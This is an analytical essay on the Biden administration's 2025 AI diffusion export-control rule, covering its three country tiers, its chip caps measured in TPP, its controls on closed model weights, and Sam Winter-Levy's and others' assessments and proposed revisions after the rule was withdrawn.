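# Sam Winter-Levy on the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

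## What did the AI diffusion rule do, and why was it written?

Sam Winter-Levy is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, where he works on the geopolitics of AI. His Carnegie page lists a Princeton doctorate in politics and earlier work for *Foreign Affairs* and *The Economist*. The AI diffusion rule matters to his work because it set out in detail how widely the United States should share its AI technology, which is the question behind his articles on chip exports.

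The Biden administration released the AI diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, wrote the rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and for the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, meaning those whose weights are not published. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before that date, and BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

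### Why control chips and weights?

A developer builds an AI model by writing code for its architecture and then training it. During training, an algorithm runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) rests on the observation that weights are harder to reproduce than architectures. Architectures are often public, and a competent rival can work out those that aren't. Reproducing the weights requires repeating the training, which for the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

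A government that wants to limit who has a powerful model can therefore restrict the chips needed to make one or the weights needed to run one. Chips are easier to police because they are physical objects that officials can count. Weights are a computer file, so a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere, and whoever holds them can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, which gives the user neither the chips nor the weights.

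### From the China controls to the G42 deal

The United States first restricted these chips in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licenses to send advanced chips and computers containing them to China, and covered items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The agency worried that China would use the chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance.

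A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the technical definition of a controlled chip and extended license requirements to countries in the Persian Gulf and Central Asia. A company headquartered in China now also needed a license wherever in the world it took delivery.

Winter-Levy explains the extension in the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary published the day the rule was released. US officials feared that Chinese institutions were getting around the 2022 controls by setting up shell companies and building data centers in countries that could still import chips, or by renting computing power from foreign cloud providers, which didn't require bringing any chips into China. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were a particular concern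 because both wanted large amounts of American computing power and had close ties to China.

The new license requirement gave Washington something to bargain with, and the test case was G42, an Emirati technology company. After months of negotiation, G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment, and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Microsoft and the administration regarded this as a success, but the process was slow and frustrated most of those involved. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) point out in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that officials never reached the broader agreement they had wanted with the Emirati government. Meanwhile, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, outside the area the 2023 controls covered.

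The diffusion rule was supposed to replace this deal-by-deal work with standard terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken a step that way in October 2024, when it let data centers apply for advance approval as "validated end users", which can receive chips without a license for each shipment. The January rule built on that program. Earlier controls dealt with small numbers of chips reaching particular adversaries, but BIS officials were now concerned with very large clusters of chips in any country outside a circle of close allies, because a large cluster can train a frontier model and a model can be stolen. They also accepted that American companies would need to build abroad to keep their lead, and that foreign users would need chips to benefit from AI. Winter-Levy reads the result as a compromise between control, promotion and leverage.

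### Three tiers

The rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country, and then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three groups. (The "tiers" are Winter-Levy's shorthand; the regulation uses lists and country groups.)

Tier one contained eighteen close allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips without a license if they signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders and not to rent them to companies from outside the group for training the most advanced models. The exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so the French subsidiary of an Emirati company could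 not use it.

Tier three consisted of Macau and the states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS already presumed that it would deny their applications, and the rule did not change that.

All other countries were in tier two, which Winter-Levy also calls the middle group. It included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, and nearly all of the rule's provisions dealt with this tier.

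### How many chips could a tier two country have?

The rule measured quantities of chips by their "total processing performance", or TPP, rather than by their number. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training when the rule came out, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their area.

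Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the basic limit for a tier two country at 50,000 H100-equivalents. The regulation sets it at 790 million TPP, which works out to 15,800 TPP per H100. The other limits below are converted at the same rate.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| License-free allowance, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
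| Country cap, doubled by agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The rule gave small buyers a license-free allowance. A company in tier two could receive about 1,700 H100-equivalents each calendar year if it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it was within the limit. These purchases did not count toward the country cap because BIS counted only licensed chips.

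Larger orders needed a license and counted toward the country cap. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country since the start of 2025 reached 50,000 H100-equivalents, and after that it would refuse. The cap covered all three years combined and was the same for every country, whatever its size. Chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting toward it. If a government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could as much as double that country's cap.

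At 40 percent of an H100's theoretical speed, a common assumption for training runs, 1,700 of the chips would need more than four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the rule began to control a model's weights. With 50,000 chips it would take about two months. The country cap therefore left a country enough computing power to train such a model, provided that it could gather its whole allotment in one cluster. But the cap kept the country well behind the leaders, whose clusters BIS expected to grow every year.

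### Going beyond the cap

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user. There were two kinds, and where the company was headquartered determined which it could apply for. Chips going to either kind did not count against the host country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

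National status was for companies based in tier-two countries, such as G42. Each approval covered one company in one country, and several companies could hold the status in the same country, each with its own limit. A company's limit rose every quarter until it reached about 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. BIS set the limits to stay about twelve months, or one model generation, behind the cluster it thought a frontier developer would need.

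An applicant had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence services that US export rules restrict, and to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies from its supply chain. It also had to prevent uses that violate human rights, report its chips twice a year, and explain how it could prove they had not left the country. The rule suggests timing how long signals take to travel between the data center and secure servers nearby as one method. The text is inconsistent about the role of the applicant's government. One passage says assurances between governments "may be sought", but the list of eligibility conditions requires an arrangement between the US and the applicant's government. On the stricter reading, a company whose government had no such arrangement could not qualify.

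Universal status was for companies based in tier one or the United States, in practice mainly the big American cloud providers. A single approval let them build data centers anywhere outside tier three, after notifying BIS of each new site. A company could have no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside tier one and the United States, and no more than 7 percent in any one tier two country. The regulation also required companies headquartered in the United States to keep at least half of their AI computing power there, although Winter-Levy's January summary applies this requirement to universal users in general.

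### The control on weights

The rule also required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The requirement applied to models made abroad too, if their developers had trained them on chips subject to US export rules.

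Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. A company could also train an open model further without coming under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

This exemption also meant that the threshold for closed models would rise as open models improved. If the best open model became as capable as a closed model that takes, for example, 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10²⁶. The logic was that nobody has a reason to steal a model worse than one they can download. Developers could determine for themselves whether a model fell below the threshold or ask BIS for a ruling.

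The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted both who could receive controlled weights and where they could be hosted, and Winter-Levy's two articles each describe one of these tests. In January he wrote that companies would have to meet security standards to host the weights in tier one or tier two countries. In May he wrote that the weights could go only to entities headquartered in close allies. Under the rule, the recipient, or its ultimate parent, had to be based in the United States or a tier one country, and the facility could be anywhere outside tier three if it was secure enough. Microsoft could therefore have kept controlled weights in its own data center in Abu Dhabi. G42 could not have received them for a facility in Abu Dhabi or Paris unless it won a license, which BIS would have presumed to deny.

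From January 15, 2026, facilities would have had to meet a high federal standard for cloud security, and an outside assessor would have had to attest to this every year. The server area could not have windows. Model weights had to be stored on machines that no other organization used, and operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines, so that an intruder could not slowly copy the weights out. Staff with unescorted access needed vetting.

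No existing model met the threshold when Winter-Levy wrote in January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimates was trained using several times 10²⁶ operations. A model that crossed 10²⁶ would not necessarily have met the threshold, which also depended on the best open model of the day, and the rule was withdrawn before any developer had to make that comparison.

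### One data center, 100,000 chips

A company that wanted to open a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents in a tier two country would need almost sixty years to import them under the license-free allowance of 1,700 a year. Ordinary licenses would cover half of them, but only if nobody else in the country had used any of the cap. If the country's government had signed an agreement that doubled the cap, the company could import all 100,000, but that would use the entire national allotment through 2027.

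For a local company, national validated status would be more practical. Its limit was about 80,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and just over 100,000 in the fourth, so the data center could be full by the end of 2025 without using any of the country cap, and it could triple in size by 2027. The company would have to meet the security conditions and, on the stricter reading of the rule, the two governments would have to reach a deal.

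Alternatively, a foreign cloud provider with universal status could own the chips. Under the 7 percent limit, it would need at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 100,000 in one tier two country. An American provider of that size would have to keep about 714,000 of them in the United States. The provider would also have to run the chips itself or have another universal user run them, so an operator based in a tier two country could not.

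A data center of this size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. But under either kind of validated status, its owner could not train a controlled model there without separate permission from BIS. The owner could run such a model for customers, if the model's weights were allowed there, and could fine-tune one with up to a quarter of the original amount of training.

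## What did Winter-Levy think the rule got right, and what would it cost?

A month before BIS released its rule, Winter-Levy published *The AI Export Dilemma* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), which describes the disagreement behind the rule. It draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers in the United States, and with officials and analysts in places including Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. It groups their views into three strategies, a division Winter-Levy admits is crude, and endorses none of them. Most of its arguments come from people he interviewed or read, so they don't necessarily reflect his own opinion.

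### Control, diffusion and leverage

Supporters of control want to keep advanced chips, large clusters and frontier model weights within a small group of US allies. Winter-Levy takes their reasoning from a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that AI could speed up science enough to change the balance of power between states, perhaps within a few years. A data center in the Gulf would then be a serious liability, because the host government could steal model weights from it or seize it when a breakthrough looked close, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some supporters also argue that American and Chinese developers already have reasons to cut corners on safety testing, and that if exports bring a third or fourth country into the race, it becomes harder for everyone to slow down.

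Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell abroad as fast as they can, because cloud customers find it expensive to switch providers and whoever enters a market first may keep it. Supporters also think export controls create competitors. US restrictions on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow, and when Britain tried to keep its textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution, the main effect was that British manufacturers lost their foreign customers.

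Under a strategy of leverage, the United States sells its technology but asks for something in return. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask only for AI security measures, such as incident reporting and protection for model weights. Others would ask for almost anything, including votes at the United Nations or military basing rights. Either way, Washington has to judge how badly the other side needs its chips, because it will get little in return if it guesses too low and lose the deal if it guesses too high. Bargaining also takes time, and a Chinese company might make a deal first.

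Much of the disagreement comes down to two predictions. One is about how soon AI will transform economies and armies. If breakthroughs come soon and suddenly, even a short lead is worth a lot of lost sales. But if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, the countries that benefit most will be those that use it across their whole economies. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued that general-purpose technologies usually work this way. Besch and Winter-Levy (2025) discussed the rule in *How Will AI Export Policies Redefine U.S. Global Influence?*, a Carnegie podcast episode whose reading list included both Aschenbrenner's memo and a book by Ding.

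The other prediction is about how long the US lead in chips will last. Control and leverage both fail if buyers can get advanced chips elsewhere. Winter-Levy wrote that China couldn't make enough of them for itself and was unlikely to export them, but that forecasts of its future capacity needed "wide error bars". A short lead doesn't clearly favor any one strategy, because supporters of diffusion see it as a reason to sell now and supporters of leverage see it as a reason to bargain now.

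### A sound concept, with conditions

Winter-Levy took more of a position in January 2025, in a Carnegie Endowment commentary on the day of the rule's release and in *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework*, which Just Security published on January 21, the day after Trump took office. He read the rule as an attempt to serve all three aims. The restrictions on weights and the largest clusters were meant to maintain control. Universal status was meant to promote diffusion by American cloud providers, and national status to give the United States leverage, since companies like G42 had to accept American terms to get it.

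He thought much of this conceptual basis was sound. He also thought the rule was less drastic than it looked, because most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites supporting data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put over half of AI data center capacity in the United States and more than three quarters in the United States and tier one together.

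But Winter-Levy also called the rule highly complex and full of compromises from a long fight between agencies. It would need competent officials to avoid long licensing delays. He thought it made sense only if the United States also reformed its permitting and energy policy. Those reforms mattered because a company based in the United States had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there, so trouble getting permits or electricity at home would also have limited how much it could build in places like Abu Dhabi. The amounts of power involved were very large. According to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, the AI developer Anthropic wanted the country to add 50 gigawatts by 2027.

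Winter-Levy argued in the Just Security article that Trump had a reason to keep the rule, which Biden issued in his last week, because it gave the new president "a ready-made new bargaining chip". Trump could offer to move Poland or India into tier one in return for something he wanted, or change the conditions for national status, for instance by dropping the human rights requirements. This suits Trump's style of negotiation, but it suits the rule's purpose less well. BIS had written standard terms to get away from case-by-case deals, and a president who traded places in the tiers would be making such deals again. The rule would at least have given the talks a starting point, because a country that refused to negotiate would still have had its basic cap.

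Using chips as leverage had support in both parties. On January 2, before the rule was released, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China Select Committee (2025) urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with it. They wanted tougher terms than BIS later adopted, including a ban on advanced chips for any country that hosts a Chinese military base. They conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" about the draft's complexity.

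The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also backed the rule's main aims. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that even a short pause in controls could let smugglers and stockpilers move large numbers of chips. But while the rule set caps for every country in tier two, the paper recommended keeping something like them only for countries that might overtake the United States, and it named just two, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

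Anthropic told the government that the framework was an opportunity to extend the US lead. Winter-Levy counts its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a supporter, citing an op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) called for strong export controls a week before the rule's release. Anthropic buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, so it had less to lose from export caps than Nvidia did. Amodei later said the rule was of "less immediate concern" to him.

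### Would China fill the gap?

Companies that disliked the rule argued that it would send customers to China. Ken Glueck, an executive at the software and cloud company Oracle, started arguing against it before it came out. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, ranked the proposal as the worst government technology idea in history, and Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, said it would shrink the world chip market for US firms by 80 percent and give that share to the Chinese. Winter-Levy quotes him as calling it "the most destructive" rule ever to hit the industry, but Glueck wrote "one of the most destructive". The 80 percent figure is hard to believe if more than three quarters of AI data center capacity was in the United States and tier one, where most sales could continue.

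Winter-Levy attributes the same argument to Nvidia, although Nvidia's public statement is vaguer and predicts a loss of American competitiveness without naming any Chinese rival. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* makes the argument more carefully. It says that tier-two customers need to know they'll be able to buy more computing power in future years, and that if they doubt it, they may choose another supplier long before their country reaches its cap. Microsoft compared the danger to China's rise in 5G telecommunications.

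Winter-Levy considered some of this opposition self-serving but took the argument seriously. In his release-day commentary, he reported the administration's reply that there was no evidence China could export large numbers of AI chips, and that Huawei didn't appear to have built a single data center abroad with its own advanced chips. A week later, in the Just Security article, he argued himself that countries wanting advanced chips had no real Chinese alternative for the moment, though he added that this might change.

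Even critics of the rule agreed with him that China's ability to supply chips was limited in the short term. Harithas puts Huawei's 910B chip at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. He also cites a projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025. At those speeds, replacing 50,000 H100s for a single country would take roughly 125,000 to 175,000 of the 910Bs, or 7 to 10 percent of the projected total. Small buyers could still get American chips without a license, so the customers with the strongest reason to turn to China were those with very large orders, which China was least able to fill.

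The reply is weaker for running models than for training them. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy had reported the view that answering users' queries may need fewer of the best chips, so China might attract a government by offering it a local data center where the United States offered only a remote service. Beijing could also send some chips abroad for political reasons despite a shortage at home, if it thinks a foothold is worth giving them up.

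Winter-Levy's reply depends on how long the shortage lasts. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, cites estimates that Huawei's output that year would be at most little more than 2 percent of American production, adjusted for the chips' performance. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) explains how China might close that gap. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of the Dutch company ASML's 2024 sales of immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and the institute warns that China could use them to produce near-frontier chips at scale. The length of the shortage therefore depends on how well the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking equipment, which the diffusion rule didn't cover.

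### Allies in the second tier

Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in tier two (Winter-Levy says almost two dozen), along with India and Israel. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists seventeen EU countries in tier two and reports members' concern that the tiers would divide the EU's single market. Virkkunen and Šefčovič, in a *Joint Statement* for the European Commission, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In Poland, PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* warned of damage to the country's digital strategy and tension inside the EU. Microsoft, which had just announced a $700 million expansion of its Polish data centers, pointed out that Trump was pressing Europe to buy more American goods at the same time.

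Winter-Levy had anticipated this. In 2024, one of his industry sources said that country caps could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far the United States trusted each government. In January 2025, he wrote that other countries might see the rule as coercion and as proof that Washington wanted to entrench American companies at their expense. He argued that some tension was unavoidable, but that the rule would have little practical effect on most countries because few have both the ambition and the ability to build major AI data centers.

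For those few the effect could be large. Harithas thought Malaysia would suffer most. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have exceeded the limit on the computing power a company could put in one country. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysia's capacity, which shows why BIS was worried. India came next, with about 3,000 megawatts planned. The billionaire Mukesh Ambani had recently announced a 3,000-megawatt campus there, which would be the largest in the world.

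Harithas also rejects the idea that countries won't mind a limit they would never have reached. He argues that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it that it isn't allowed to try. This seems right, and Winter-Levy's reply, which is about lost computing power, doesn't really answer it. Much of the offense came from the ranking, which applied to Latvia as much as to India. Offering promotion to tier one as a reward would have drawn even more attention to the ranking. By May, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, again for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), were recommending better treatment for India, Israel and Poland.

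### The cost of complying

Winter-Levy describes the security conditions for universal status as "relatively straightforward". Harithas counts nineteen requirements, from staff vetting to the disposal of old equipment, and applications had to go through four federal departments. Glueck objected that providers would have to meet the federal cloud security standard, which was designed for sensitive government data. According to Glueck, thousands of commercial data centers around the world don't meet it and have no reason to.

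Microsoft disagreed with Oracle here. It wanted to abolish the caps but keep the security standards, and it asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to speed up approvals. According to Harithas, this is because the biggest cloud providers already work under similar standards. Local operators in tier two usually don't, and they might also have to replace cheap Chinese networking equipment.

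Delay could hurt such an operator more than the paperwork would. Developers borrow heavily to build data centers and count on customers arriving quickly, so an operator still waiting for approval could owe loan payments on a building with no chips in it. Harithas expects many would give up and lease the space to an American cloud provider, which could fill it at once. That outcome would fit Washington's aims, since Winter-Levy says officials wanted American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers.

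Winter-Levy answers concerns about the rule's burden by saying that one approval would replace a long series of licenses. That holds for the Gulf states, which had needed licenses since 2023, and Harithas agrees that the Emirates would welcome the clarity. It doesn't help companies in Malaysia or India, because they had been able to buy the same chips without a license and the whole procedure was new to them. Everyone also depended on BIS to process applications promptly, and CNAS urged the administration to match any revised rule to what the government could implement and enforce.

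### Would countries look for other suppliers?

Harithas worries less about what Huawei could sell in 2025 than about what governments would decide to do over the following decade. A tier-two country would know that the United States meant to keep it a generation behind, and its position would get worse with time because BIS had fixed the caps in units of computing power while the leading companies kept building larger clusters. A cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would allow only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

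He doubts that these countries would simply switch to China. They might instead pool their money to develop a "Third Way" that combines open models with modest chips for particular industrial tasks, perhaps using RISC-V, a chip architecture anyone can use without paying for a license. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) likewise predicted that the rule would encourage countries to build computing systems without American technology. Winter-Levy partly concedes the point, writing that the rule gave countries strong short-term reasons to work with American providers but might strengthen their long-term reasons to find other sources.

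Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said on a Lawfare podcast that US officials were counting on other countries finding it very hard to build their own advanced chips, because the supply chain is so narrow and depends so heavily on specialized expertise. Harithas partly agrees, since he calls most RISC-V work on AI early-stage and says that even China struggles to match the best chips. An independent group of middle powers therefore looks like a distant prospect. Countries are more likely to move away from American suppliers if China catches up, in which case the long-run danger is mostly the backfill problem, only later.

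Open models could make a difference sooner. A few days after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and that was nearly as good as the best American ones. In a discussion with Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Winter-Levy cited the company's claim that training had cost less than $6 million. Fatih Oktay argued in The Diplomat that the country cap was now pointless, because DeepSeek had needed only a little over 2,000 chips and a tier two country could have 50,000.

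Oktay goes too far, because a country also needs chips to run a model for millions of users, and Harithas notes that China itself was still short of computing power for that. But DeepSeek weakened the case for control. BIS wanted to keep most of the world about a year behind the frontier, and a government could now close much of that gap by downloading a model, which the rule allowed.

Harithas accepts that offending the middle tier might be justified if human-level AI were only two or three years away, but he thinks it would be a mistake if the United States wants to control AI infrastructure for the long term. In December, Winter-Levy had described a similar choice between short and long timelines. He wrote in January that the results of OpenAI's o3 models had made predictions of AI's transformative power more credible, but he didn't say in either of his articles that month how soon he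 expected the transformation.

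## What did Winter-Levy want in place of the rule?

In his release-day commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy wrote that the rule was not the only way to reach its goals. But he added that if Trump scrapped it, his administration would still have to stop China from getting around the chip controls, decide how to share AI technology with countries with growing ties to China, and keep critical data centers under the control of the United States and its allies.

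Winter-Levy and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a fellow in the same Carnegie program, compared ways of doing this in their article of May 8, 2025, five days before the administration announced the withdrawal. The administration had already signaled that it wanted a simpler rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, seven Republican senators had urged the Commerce Secretary in April to withdraw the rule because they thought it burdened US companies and would lead other countries to buy cheap Chinese substitutes.

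The article considers four options for the administration: revising the tiers, keeping advanced chips almost entirely in the United States, repealing the rule without replacing it, or bargaining with each country separately. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred revising the tiers. Each of the other options puts one of the rule's three aims (control, promotion and leverage) ahead of the other two, and they expected each to fail for a different practical reason. After the withdrawal, the law firm Jenner & Block listed similar possible replacements: stricter worldwide licensing without tiers, new controls on smuggling hotspots, and bilateral negotiations.

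### An American monopoly

The United States would keep advanced AI at home by requiring a license to export more than a small number of chips to any country, including its closest allies, and would normally refuse to grant one. Supporters see an arms race with China and fear smuggling, spying and the seizure of data centers abroad. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that such a program would have to gather AI chips as the Manhattan Project gathered uranium.

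They expected this policy to slow American companies down. The United States would probably struggle to supply enough electricity for all the data centers its companies wanted to build, and Australia, Canada and Norway could help. Companies like Google and Microsoft also need data centers near their customers, because some countries don't let data leave their territory and because distance makes a service slower. Without nearby data centers, American companies would be at a disadvantage in almost every foreign market, and Chinese competitors could eventually replace them.

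Allies might also retaliate. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment that chip factories use, and the United States needs their help to keep it from China. They could refuse to ban more sales or to limit repairs on machines already in China. At worst, they could lift their existing restrictions, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. Washington could respond with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. But the authors thought using it broadly would be risky.

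This is the strongest part of their case against a monopoly. Winter-Levy's answer to the backfill argument depends on China being short of advanced chips, and a policy that drove away Japan and the Netherlands could end that shortage.

### Repeal without a replacement

The mild version of this option would restore the controls in force before January 2025, which covered arms-embargoed countries and some other countries, mainly in the Persian Gulf and Central Asia. The drastic version would keep controls only on the arms-embargoed countries.

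Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's article argues for keeping the tiers, but it concedes that the mild version "would be far from the worst outcome". The administration seemed to be planning something close to that version. Officials apparently meant to repeal the whole rule, keep the older controls, and add new ones for countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where smuggling had become a problem. The authors called this a reasonable short-term response to pressure from companies.

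They objected that smugglers would relocate, as they had moved to Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls. If Washington added controls there, they expected smugglers to try India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Officials would have to keep adding countries until they tired of this and returned to something like the tiers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives some support for this in the rule, which cites reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in a range of countries without controls. But moving takes time and money, since smugglers need new front companies and shipping routes, so chasing them from country to country could still reduce the number of chips that reach China. A worldwide license requirement would leave them fewer places to go, but it would also create paperwork for many honest buyers.

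The authors' other worry was mostly about the drastic version, or about overly generous deals with the Gulf states. They feared that Washington would lose its leverage and that data centers would move to countries that offer subsidies, flexible regulations and lower wages but don't share American interests. Wages probably matter least, because a data center employs few people once it is built. Subsidies, energy and quick permits matter more, so the domestic reforms that Winter-Levy called for in January would also help here.

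### Bargaining with each country

Like a monopoly, this option would start with a worldwide license requirement. But Washington would offer to relax it for any government that gave something in return, such as lower tariffs, more military spending, or lighter regulation of American technology companies.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were open to bargaining. They wanted the United States to make the Gulf states stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, and thought it could ask India to lower trade barriers, buy American oil and gas instead of Russian, and act against chip smuggling. But they doubted that the government had enough people to negotiate with dozens of countries at once, since the G42 deal alone had taken months. They also worried that officials in a hurry might make bad deals, such as letting a country have cutting-edge chips in return for buying more American soybeans.

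Until a country reached a deal, companies would need licenses to sell there. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each review an application and vote to refuse it or add conditions. They may go back to the company with questions several times. If their staff can't agree, the dispute goes to more senior officials and, in theory, up to the president. The authors expected thousands of applications, with no general policy to help officials decide them. They thought the United States might end up exporting almost nothing without having chosen to.

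The diffusion rule relied on the same four departments, so a tiered system could have delays too. But when officials fall behind under a tiered system, allies can still buy without licenses and small buyers elsewhere can use their license-free allowance, whereas under pure bargaining every sale has to wait. BIS estimated that the diffusion rule would add only 800 submissions to its workload. That looks low for a worldwide rule, and one of the changes that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed would have increased the number of submissions.

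### More favored countries and a higher cap for India

They proposed five changes to the tiers. The first was to let more countries into the favored group, which would grow from 18 members to at least 38. They named Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe, and suggested adding Iceland and the rest of the European Union. They argued that these countries posed little risk of smuggling, were important markets for American cloud providers, and resented being left out. Muzikarova (2025) had warned a month earlier that Central and Eastern Europeans might look to China if they couldn't rely on the United States.

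The authors say the smuggling risk in these countries is "currently" low. By their own argument, it could rise once other routes close, and BIS would have less information about it. In tier two, sellers had to send BIS the buyer's certificate for every license-free shipment. In tier one, they had to send it only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents. A smuggler would still need a company that appeared to belong to a tier one owner, but could order thousands of chips through it before BIS received any paperwork.

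The second change was to tell countries in the middle group that they could earn a place in the favored group. The rule let governments negotiate a higher cap but didn't mention promotion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that offering promotion openly would give Washington more leverage and make the policy look less like a permanent exclusion of the Global South. They advised against listing exact requirements, to leave room to bargain.

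This leaves a government guessing at what it has to do. BIS had already said that it chose tier-one countries because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The first criterion could have become a published standard. The first two proposals are also in tension, because the first would give Poland and Israel a place in the favored group without asking for anything in return, while the second would use such places to bargain.

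India would stay in the middle group with a higher cap, and could raise it further through a government agreement. The authors thought that 50,000 H100-equivalents would cover much commercial use in most countries, but that India would reach the limit quickly because of its size. They didn't say how high India's cap should be. With servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s use roughly 70 megawatts, and India had about 3,000 megawatts of data centers planned, though not all of that was for AI. Chips owned by validated end users didn't count toward the cap, so raising it would mainly have helped companies that couldn't get validated status or didn't want it.

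None of the five changes would directly loosen the control on model weights, although Winter-Levy had noted in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that a person could support controls on chips while opposing controls on software. Enlarging the favored group would have changed who could receive weights, because BIS used one list of countries for several purposes. If Israel joined the list, an Israeli company could buy unlimited chips, apply for universal status, and receive controlled weights at any sufficiently secure site outside tier three. Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins knew that the list covered both chips and weights, but they didn't propose splitting it.

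### A smaller license-free allowance

The third change is the only one of the five aimed directly at smuggling. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to cut the license-free allowance from about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year to about 300, then double it each year for three years as chips improved. They argued that research and small businesses rarely need 1,700, and that a buyer could set up several shell companies and use the allowance of each. BIS had tried to prevent this by counting all subsidiaries of a parent company together, but it relied on buyers' certificates, so a smuggler who hid the common ownership could sign several.

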